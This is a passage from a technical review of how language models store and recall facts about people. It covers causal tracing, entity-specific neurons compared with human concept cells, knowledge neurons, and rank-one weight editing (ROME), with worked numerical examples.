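2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Barack" and "Obama". The model can then hardly tell whom the prompt is about, and the probability of "Michelle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one of the saved vectors, such as the one at "Obama" after layer 15. The model computes everything that follows as usual.

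If the probability of "Michelle" recovers, the restored vector contains information from the name that later layers can use. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Run | Probability of "Michelle" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 |
| Name corrupted | 0.10 |
| Name corrupted, middle-layer vector at "Obama" restored | 0.40 |
| Name corrupted, middle-layer vector at "Barack" restored | 0.12 |

The total effect of the noise is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The indirect effect of the vector at "Obama" is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so restoring this one vector recovers 60% of what the noise removed. Restoring the vector at "Barack" recovers only 4%.

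Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, could complete correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

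To separate the effects of MLP layers and attention, the team restored only what each had added to the stream at the last token of the name. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. The best group of MLP layers raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention. When they restored early vectors at the name but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, the early vectors lost their effect, which suggests that this effect depends on how the MLP layers process the name. The team took this as evidence that the middle MLP layers store facts, and developed a method for editing weights there. Whether tracing predicts where edits work is a separate question.

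There are exceptions to these averages. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame" rather than the end of her name. The model may have guessed from the French title without recalling anything about her. A high score in causal tracing therefore shows that a vector helps produce the answer, but not that the vector identifies the person.

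### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Causal tracing can show that a vector at the name matters, but not how information gets from there to the final position. Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues prevented the final position from attending to the name in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. Information about the relation reached the final position before information about the name, even when the name came first in the prompt.

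The team also examined what the name's vector contained by that stage. They multiplied it by the model's output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the person, leaving out common words. For the American footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that early MLP layers add many of a person's attributes to the vector. However, the test measured related words rather than correct answers, and this way of reading words from intermediate vectors is only approximate.

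In the last step, the model picks out one attribute. The team counted an extraction when at least one attention layer added a vector to the final position whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. Blocking attention to the name cut the share of GPT-2's correct predictions with an extraction from 68.2% to 30.2%. The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the name's own vector, so the attention heads were not simply copying the most prominent word. Replacing the name's vector with an earlier version, from before the MLP layers had added most of the attributes, also reduced extraction by up to half.

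Some of the knowledge may be in the attention heads themselves. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights directly linked one of the name's tokens to the answer, so these models probably don't store facts about people only in the MLP layers.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes extraction as the addition of scores from different heads. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", some heads attend to the name and raise the scores of things connected with Jordan, whether or not they are sports. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of sports in general. A third kind attends to both. If the first group adds 2 points each to "basketball" and "Chicago", and the second adds 2 points each to "basketball" and "tennis", basketball scores highest with 4, so a head can contribute to a correct answer without representing the complete fact.

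When a question has several correct answers, such as the names of a person's children, the model also has to avoid repeating answers it has already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) applied causal tracing to such questions and found that both the subject's name and the earlier answers affect the model's next answer.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain one kind of recall in much more detail. They chose 1,500 athletes whose sport the model Pythia 2.8B could name, all in baseball, basketball or American football. To find which parts of the model were necessary for each athlete, they replaced the outputs of other parts with averages or with activations from other prompts.

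The circuit they found fits the account of Geva and colleagues. Layers 0 and 1 combine the name's tokens at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear rule can extract the sport. Much later, attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, copy the sport to the final position. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear rule built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The same rule was already about 90% accurate on the vectors at layer 6.

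The text before the name made little difference. The team removed that text and all attention from layer 2 onwards, and could still read the sport correctly for 85% of athletes at layer 6 and for up to 94% at later layers. Evidently the model retrieves an athlete's sport when it processes the name, before anyone has asked about it. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace the first two layers with a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

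This sum can't identify a person by itself. If a linear rule gave each part of a name its own basketball score, the scores would satisfy

Michael Jordan + Tim Duncan = Michael Duncan + Tim Jordan.

A linear rule that gave both real players high scores would have to give a high score to at least one of the invented combinations, so the network needs a nonlinear step that responds only when two tokens occur together. A single neuron could do this by computing ReLU(M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael, J is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is otherwise 0. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

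The Google DeepMind team first tested whether neurons recognise a whole name in one step and then supply all of the person's facts. If so, the MLP layers should work independently of each other, but cutting the connections between them clearly impaired recall. The neurons with the most direct influence on the predicted sport should also combine the parts of the name themselves, but a typical one did only about 23% of the combining, and earlier layers did the rest.

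The team also tested whether the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. They found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan and switched off each neuron in the five layers, one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The main exception was a pair of dates, the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics. This is evidence against a single neuron supplying all the facts about Jordan, whereas one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B did affect recall of Obama in general. But the test covered only one person in one model, and other neurons may have compensated for each one switched off.

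A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into an almost random code, so that similar names no longer resemble each other, and that later layers look up the code. In its pure form, this predicts that the sport can't be read from the scrambling layers, but the accuracy of reading it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers did partly break up the sum of first name and surname, so a mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, though the team found it very hard to confirm or rule out.

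They did find one neuron that was fairly easy to interpret. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and removing it made the model noticeably worse at predicting baseball. But it responded to a sport rather than a person, and also to the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia.

The team considers its attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron mostly a failure. This may be partly due to the task. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict what George Brett plays, so the network has no general rule to learn. Training can spread the lookup across the roughly 50,000 neurons in these layers in any way that works, and the result may have no simple description.

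### Known and unknown names

A model may also be given names it has no facts about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name at all. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for features active on one group but not the other.

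The best features came from the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One, a "known entity" feature, was active for names such as Michael Jordan and LeBron James. Another was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented player Wilson Brown. The "known entity" feature can't represent Jordan in particular, because it is also active for well-known films and songs. It indicates only that the model probably has something to recall.

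To test whether the model uses these features, the team replaced the vector x with x + αd at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the question, where d is a feature's direction and α sets the strength of the addition. With the "unknown" direction added, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. With the "known" direction added, it refused slightly less often overall and invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment shows that these directions can control refusal, but it may exaggerate their usual influence because the added vector was about twice as long as the original.

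The features also affect recall. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name made the heads that extract attributes attend less to it, while adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. So the features that mark a name as known or unknown seem to help determine whether the model retrieves facts about the person.

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a more detailed study of the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the model was only continuing a text, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

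They traced this difference with an approximate copy of the model's computations, built from interpretable features. In the assistant, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal, while nothing suppresses it for Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave odd answers such as "Hypothetical".

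Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work needed activations much stronger than normal. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also recognise a name without having the facts to answer a question about that person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened the refusal, and then guessed a paper from his field. If someone removed facts about a person from a model but left the name familiar, the model might likewise make up facts instead of declining to answer.

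### When other layers compensate

When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate and hide its importance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced for a different prompt.

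In one example, the researchers disabled attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that normally adds 10 points to the score for "baseball" could therefore lower that score by only 3, which would understate the layer's contribution.

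Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so encourages backups, cannot explain the compensation because this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models also compensate, though imperfectly, for the loss of individual attention heads.

These studies mostly concerned information arriving at the final position. The backup sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found work earlier, when the model adds attributes to the name's tokens. Suppose two sets of layers can each supply "Michelle". A researcher who disables them one at a time will see the same answer each time and might conclude that neither matters. In causal tracing, by contrast, restoring either set may bring "Michelle" back, so each can look like the place where the model stores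 the fact.

Geva and colleagues disabled ten neighbouring layers together, which helps if the backup is nearby. This may miss a backup in a distant part of the network, and Hochman and colleagues found that the layers involved in recalling one fact need not be adjacent.

### Newer models and reworded prompts

The general pattern has held up fairly well in newer models, but the roles of MLP layers and attention vary. Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first layers played a larger role. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads in both Gemma 2 models combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract the attributes.

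Qwen models may differ more. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the strongest early effects in the attention layers of Qwen-based models, but in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL and a small Llama 3.2 model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found an early contribution from attention in Qwen, but describes it as secondary to that of the MLP layers. In all four models it tested, the main early site was in the MLP layers at the last token of the name, and disabling those layers confirmed this.

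Two of the newer studies also included diffusion language models, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. Restoring the MLP outputs in all layers gave a recovery score of 0.967. Restoring only the early ones gave 0.917, and restoring only the late ones gave 0.207. The pattern was similar in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B. When the missing word was the name instead of the answer, the same process ran with the roles of name and answer exchanged. Early MLP processing of names is therefore not just a side effect of training a model to predict the next word.

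It is less clear that causal tracing can find the layer responsible for a particular fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three differently worded prompts. The effect peaked at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for the third. For the Space Needle in Seattle, the peak moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, and they concern landmarks, not people. All five peaks are in the broad middle range that Meng and colleagues identified, so they don't contradict the general pattern. But the peak for a single fact moved by as many as eight layers with rewording, so a peak at one layer is weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

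## Single neurons that stand for one person in a language model, compared with human concept cells

Causal tracing identifies layers, each with thousands of neurons. Yona and colleagues instead looked for a single MLP neuron that is active whenever a text mentions a particular person. They call such neurons entity cells and present their work as a test of the grandmother-cell hypothesis in language models. Their results are probably the best evidence so far that one unit can control access to a model's information about one person, but most of them come from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B.

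### Finding a neuron for each name

The team chose 200 popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. They were 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 other things, mostly films and television series. The team gave seven models short phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They then compared each activation with the same neuron's activity on 399 general prompts. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the neuron exceeds its usual level. A neuron's stability score for one subject is

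S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + 0.000001),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the prompts about that subject. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell. Here are three neurons with made-up values:

| Neuron | z on first prompt | z on second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
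| B | 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 404 |

Neuron A should score higher than neuron B because it responds just as strongly and more consistently. But neuron C scores higher than both, although it is only slightly more active than usual. This can easily happen because the team used only two prompts per subject, and some of the model's roughly half a million neurons will give nearly equal values for both prompts by chance. The score also doesn't compare one person with another, so a neuron that responded equally to every name could still score well.

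The results make it unlikely that most of the cells are accidents. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most misspellings and rewordings of his name. The FBI's top neuron was the same for the acronym and the full name, and Paris's was the same in several scripts. The 200 subjects had 197 different top neurons, so the search wasn't just finding a general name detector.

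In this model, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The score probably favours early layers somewhat. It is higher for neurons that respond the same way whether the phrase is about Trump's origin or his role, and in early layers less of that information can have reached the vector at his name. However, with the same score, the top cells in the four models from other families were spread over more layers and were generally deeper, so the score alone doesn't confine them to early layers.

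### Suppressing and activating the cells

To test whether the cells affect recall, the team scaled the cells' activations while the model processed prompts about each subject. Multiplying the activation of Obama's cell (neuron 10,941 in layer 2) by −3 cut the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left its score for Trump at 0.996. The low end of the scale is the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces Obama's. The change therefore removed most of the advantage that Obama's name gives the model over an unfamiliar one, though the model could still continue the text fluently.

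Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 removes its usual contribution and also subtracts three times that amount. Suppose several neurons together add 5 units of an "Obama" direction to the residual stream, and this neuron supplies 1 of them. Switching it off leaves 4 units, which may be enough for the model to recognise him. Multiplying its output by −3 leaves only 1. The experiment therefore shows that this neuron can selectively block recall of Obama, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. This difference may partly explain why the Google DeepMind team, which switched neurons off one at a time in Pythia, found no single neuron that mattered for most facts about Michael Jordan.

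Across all 200 subjects, 131 cells passed an automated check for a substantial loss of recall about the matching subject without general damage to the model. The team then tested whether activating each of these 131 cells would make the model recall facts about its subject. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many subjects, and activated one cell at that position. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

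With the real name in place, the model met this standard on 109 of 262 questions. On those questions, activating the right cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating a different subject's cell succeeded only 1.8% of the time, as did using the average vector alone. Activating more cells hardly helped, since 41 of 79 subjects passed with their best cell and 42 with their top five. Setting the activation of one neuron was often enough to make the model answer as if the name were present. Presumably, the neuron's fixed output vector identifies the subject and later layers supply the facts.

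However, the team chose the activation strength separately for each subject, trying nine values from 1 to 200 and reporting the best. A strength of 1 reproduces the cell's normal difference from the average. Picking the best value probably inflates the 63.3%, though it's unlikely to explain the whole difference from 1.8%. A success at strength 200 is also weak evidence of what the cell does at its normal activation.

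### Which people and which models

Only 26 of the 48 cells for people passed the suppression check, compared with 56 of the 82 for places. Six of those 26 are for names that many people share (David, Francis, Jacob, Paul, Peter and Prince), and three are for the gods Krishna, Rama and Thor. That leaves 17 reasonably clear cases of a cell for one particular person. Popular subjects were more likely to have a reliable cell, but the cells for George Washington, Mark Twain, Elizabeth II and Muhammad Ali all failed the check.

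The effects were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Passed the suppression check (of 200) | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In these four other models, different forms of a name led to the same top cell only 30–50% of the time. In OLMo, suppressing one subject's cell also impaired recall of the control subject. The remaining two models are closely related to Qwen2.5-7B. Its chat version had the same top cell as the original for 190 of the 200 subjects, as expected if the extra training changed the weights only slightly. The newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker results, and its Obama and Trump tests were so noisy that the team used London and Paris to illustrate the effect. Models without good entity cells may use combinations of neurons instead.

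It is also unclear whether some of the cells listed for Qwen2.5-7B represent a person or part of a name. One neuron is the top cell for both Troy and Helen of Troy, another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the team measured the activations at that word. The Troy neuron passed the suppression check for Troy but failed it for Helen, so it probably represents the city, or just the word.

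Names with the same ending don't always share a neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. Closely connected subjects don't always share one either, since New York and New York City have different neurons, as do "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam". The three pairs that do share a neuron have both a common ending and a close connection, so we can't tell from them which matters more. This ambiguity is a serious problem for people with the same surname. A neuron for the word "Obama" would affect recall of Barack Obama but not of Trump, just as a neuron for Barack Obama himself would, so Michelle Obama would have been a better control than Trump.

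### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Researchers had earlier looked for neurons that express a single fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. For each prompt, they gave every MLP neuron the score

a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0),

where a is the neuron's normal activation, P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is v, and P′ is the slope of P. The score is therefore the amount of probability that disappears if someone sets this one neuron to zero. If BERT normally gives "Shanghai" a probability of 0.40 but only 0.34 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.06.

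They kept the neurons that scored well on most rewordings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 per fact. They had adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five, so this figure doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

Knowledge neurons are quite different from entity cells. The three neurons for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding don't respond to every mention of him. Their average activation was 3.58 for a sentence about his birth in Shanghai, but −0.31 for a phrase describing him as a midfielder for Shanghai Shenhua. Most knowledge neurons are also in BERT's last layers, where the model produces its answer, whereas the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in the early layers that process the name.

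Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter in the forum thread *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers* objected that disrupting a fact doesn't show that the disrupted neurons store it, or that they do nothing else. The commenter also doubted the team's way of changing facts, which was to add the new answer's vector to a knowledge neuron's output weights. Doing this to any active neuron should make the new answer more likely. A later version of the paper reported that the new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never when the team altered random neurons. This comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because most random neurons are probably inactive on a given prompt.

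Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to find neurons for grammar. In BERT, one neuron was important for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the second made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require them. Suppression reversed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. They conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use that don't qualify as knowledge. The grammar neurons show that the method can pick up any neuron that makes the right word more likely, whatever the reason, but they don't rule out neurons for facts.

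In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) later adapted the method to multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B. On questions about school subjects, changing the neurons it selected affected unrelated questions as much as related ones. When they gave less weight to neurons shared by many questions and removed the most common ones, suppression affected related questions 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones.

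Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the original scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The same eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. If those neurons stored the fact, the probability should have fallen. Balogh compares them to highway signs, which direct drivers without containing the destinations. But the experiment covered only one layer of one small model. In BERT, facts of different kinds shared almost no knowledge neurons, so the same criticism may not apply there.

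The knowledge neurons identified for a fact can also change when the fact is reworded. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found this for many facts, in several models and with several ways of choosing the neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) proposes studying learned features instead of single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated facts. In the examples tested, entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were more selective than knowledge neurons and more consistent across rewordings, possibly because a name is simpler to detect than a fact.

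### Comparison with concept cells

The table compares entity cells with human concept cells and with the neuron for Donald Trump in the vision model CLIP.

| Criterion | Human concept cells | Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B | CLIP's Trump neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Respond to few of the pictures shown, sometimes including associates | Mostly a different cell for each subject, with three shared pairs | Strong responses nearly all to Trump, weaker ones to associates |
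| Invariance | Different pictures of one person | Misspellings, acronyms and other scripts, in a few examples | Photographs, caricatures and effigies |
| Media | Pictures, written names and spoken names | Text | Pictures, including pictures of text |
| Context | Similar responses to a person in different stories | Two short phrases per subject | Many kinds of pictures |
| Units per person | Perhaps 125,000 to 5 million | One is often enough to affect recall, but the total is unknown | One main neuron, plus others shared with other people |
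| Sampling | Neurons near the wires, about 100 pictures | Every MLP neuron, 200 popular subjects | Neurons the researchers found interesting |
| Causal role | Not shown | Shown for many subjects | Not tested for recognising Trump |

It's harder to test the selectivity of human cells. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) argues that directly testing whether a cell responds to only one concept is impossible, because it would take enormous numbers of stimuli. The study instead fitted statistical models to existing recordings. A model in which all neurons are equally selective fitted extremely badly. For the hippocampus, a better fit came from a model in which 7% of the cells each respond to about 2.6% of things and the rest are almost silent. If a person recognises 20,000 things, a cell in the active group would respond to about 520 of them, rather than to just one, as a grandmother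 cell would.

In a language model, it is easy to test directly what a cell responds to. A researcher could run millions of sentences through Qwen2.5-7B and list everything that activates Obama's cell. Yona and colleagues started with 200 subjects and searched for the best neuron for each, so the cells they found could also respond to many people outside that set.

Concept cells respond to more kinds of media than the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B do. For example, Roy cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, his written name and his spoken name, but to no other picture, text or sound in the session. Qwen2.5-7B processes only text, so the equivalent test would need a model that also accepts pictures and sound.

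Concept cells can also respond to the thought of a person, without any name or picture. When patients in a study by Niediek and colleagues retold a story from memory, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared. An entity cell in layer 2 may not be able to do anything similar. If a text refers to Obama as "the 44th president", the model may identify him only several layers later, too late for the layer 2 cell to respond to those words. The cell would then detect only the various forms of his name.

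The brain also uses far more units for each person than a language model does. The two-population figures for the hippocampus imply that about 0.18% of its cells (2.6% of 7%) respond to each person, close to the 0.23% at which the estimate by Waydo and colleagues peaked. *When shared concept cells support associations* uses the 0.23% figure and assumes that the brain assigns cells to concepts at random. Among a billion neurons, each person would then have about 2.3 million cells, and two unrelated people would share about 5,300 of them. Sharing is thus normal in the brain, and losing one cell should make almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing one neuron can block most recall of Obama, but other neurons may also respond to him.

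The success rates aren't comparable, because one is a share of recorded units and the other is a share of subjects. Niediek and colleagues found 86 concept cells, which made up 6% of the units that happened to be near their wires. In Qwen2.5-7B, a search through every MLP neuron found a working cell for 131 of 200 subjects (66%). At one cell per subject, those cells make up only about 0.02% of the model's MLP neurons.

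The causal evidence is much stronger for entity cells than for concept cells, because nobody can selectively reverse or activate all of one person's concept cells in a patient. But to try to change a single fact, Obama's marriage, Yona and colleagues trained a whole vector to add at Obama's name in the cell's layer, rather than relying on the cell's activation. The training aimed to change the answer to four prompts about his wife while preserving six other facts, such as his birthplace and party. Such a vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and affects the model only while the researchers are adding it.

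## Changing one fact about a person by rewriting weights

Knowledge editing changes a fact permanently by rewriting some of a model's weights, unlike adding a vector to its activations. Most editing methods rewrite MLP layers, partly because of evidence from causal tracing. These methods can change a model's answer about one person in seconds.

### Three tests for an edit

Suppose a model has learned that Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, works for Meta, and someone wants it to answer "Boeing" instead. Researchers use three tests to judge the edit:

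| Test | Example prompt | Desired answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edit works on its own prompt | "Anya Briar Forger works for" | Boeing |
| Generality: it carries over to rewordings | "The company that employs Anya Briar Forger is" | Boeing |
| Locality: unrelated answers stay the same | "Mark Zuckerberg works for" | Meta, as before |

An edit that made the model answer "Boeing" to every question about an employer would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, define the three scores as shares of prompts. If f(x) is the original model's answer to prompt x and f′(x) is the edited model's answer, then

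- reliability is the share of edit prompts for which f′(x) is the new answer,
- generality is the share of reworded prompts for which f′(x) is the new answer,
- locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which f′(x) = f(x).

Many studies use looser definitions. In CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' widely used set of 21,919 false facts, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. A model that gave the new answer, "Boeing", a probability of 3%, the old answer, "Meta", 2% and some other word 20% would pass, although its most likely answer would be neither company. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%. For locality, Wan and colleagues point out that earlier work often measured only how many unrelated questions the model still answered correctly. The models had answered fewer than 30% of these questions correctly before any edit, so the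 measure missed changes to the other answers.

### Finding a key and a value

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in the same paper as causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP layer. The layer's output is v = Wk, where k is the list of the layer's neuron activations and each column of W is one neuron's output vector. ROME treats W as a store in which the key k retrieves the value v. The key is the activity of the whole layer, so the method doesn't need any single neuron to represent Anya.

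An edit takes three steps:

1. Find Anya's key. ROME runs the model on her name after 50 short random texts, records the activations at the last token of the name, and averages them to get kₐ.
2. Find the new value. ROME replaces the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector and uses gradient descent to find a vector, vₐ, that makes "Boeing" very probable after "Anya Briar Forger works for". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Anya Briar Forger is a" close to the original ones, which helps preserve the rest of what the model associates with her. The weights don't change during this step.
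3. Write the pair into the matrix, so that the new matrix Ŵ satisfies Ŵkₐ = vₐ.

Many matrices satisfy the last equation, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. Let r = vₐ − Wkₐ be the required change in Anya's output, Δ the change to W, and k₁, k₂, … a sample of keys from ordinary text. The problem is to minimise

|Δk₁|² + |Δk₂|² + … subject to Δkₐ = r.

Let C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …, a matrix that records how strongly the sampled keys point in each direction. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives ΔC = Λkₐᵀ for some vector Λ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹kₐ)ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by kₐ and using Δkₐ = r gives Λ = r / (kₐᵀC⁻¹kₐ). The edit is therefore

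Δ = r(C⁻¹kₐ)ᵀ / (kₐᵀC⁻¹kₐ).

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that W already stores its old pairs with the smallest possible squared error. They estimate C once, from Wikipedia text, and reuse it for every edit. Δ is rank-one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector r, but adding it usually changes the output vector of every neuron in the layer, at least slightly.

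### An edit to a two-by-two matrix

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons and two outputs, a score for Meta and a score for Boeing. At first both neurons add to Meta's score, so W = [1 1; 0 0], where the semicolon starts a new row. Three people work for Meta. Anya Forger has the key (1, 0), so she activates only the first neuron. Luis Ortega has the key (0, 1). Anya Foster's name is similar to Anya Forger's, and so is her key, (0.8, 0.6).

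The original outputs are (1, 0) for Forger, (1, 0) for Ortega and (1.4, 0) for Foster, so the model answers "Meta" for all three. The new value for Forger is (0, 1), which makes r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). If the sampled keys are spread evenly over all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. Then

Δ = rkₐᵀ = [−1 0; 1 0] and Ŵ = W + Δ = [0 1; 1 0].

The first neuron now adds to Boeing's score instead of Meta's. Forger's output becomes (0, 1), as intended, and Ortega's doesn't change. But Foster's becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the model now answers "Boeing" for her as well.

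In general, a person with key k receives the fraction

(kₐᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₐᵀC⁻¹kₐ)

of the change r. For Foster it is 0.8, the overlap between the two keys. Wang and Sun found the same kind of interference between similar names during ordinary training.

The matrix C can reduce this interference. Suppose Foster's direction is ten times as strong in the sample as the direction at right angles to it, which gives C = [6.76 4.32; 4.32 4.24]. Her fraction falls to 0.19 and her output becomes (1.21, 0.19), so the model still answers "Meta". However, Ortega's fraction becomes −1.02, and his output changes from (1, 0) to (2.02, −1.02). The model still gives the right answer for him, but his output has changed by slightly more than Forger's. Such side effects are much easier to avoid in a real layer, which has thousands of neurons. But a C estimated from Wikipedia mainly protects directions common in Wikipedia,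 so it may give little protection to an obscure person with a similar name.

### How well ROME worked in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
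| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that scored well on all three tests. Unrestricted fine-tuning often changed the answer for similar subjects too. Limiting the weight changes made the new fact depend more on how the prompt was worded. The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues had identified were almost useless for this purpose.

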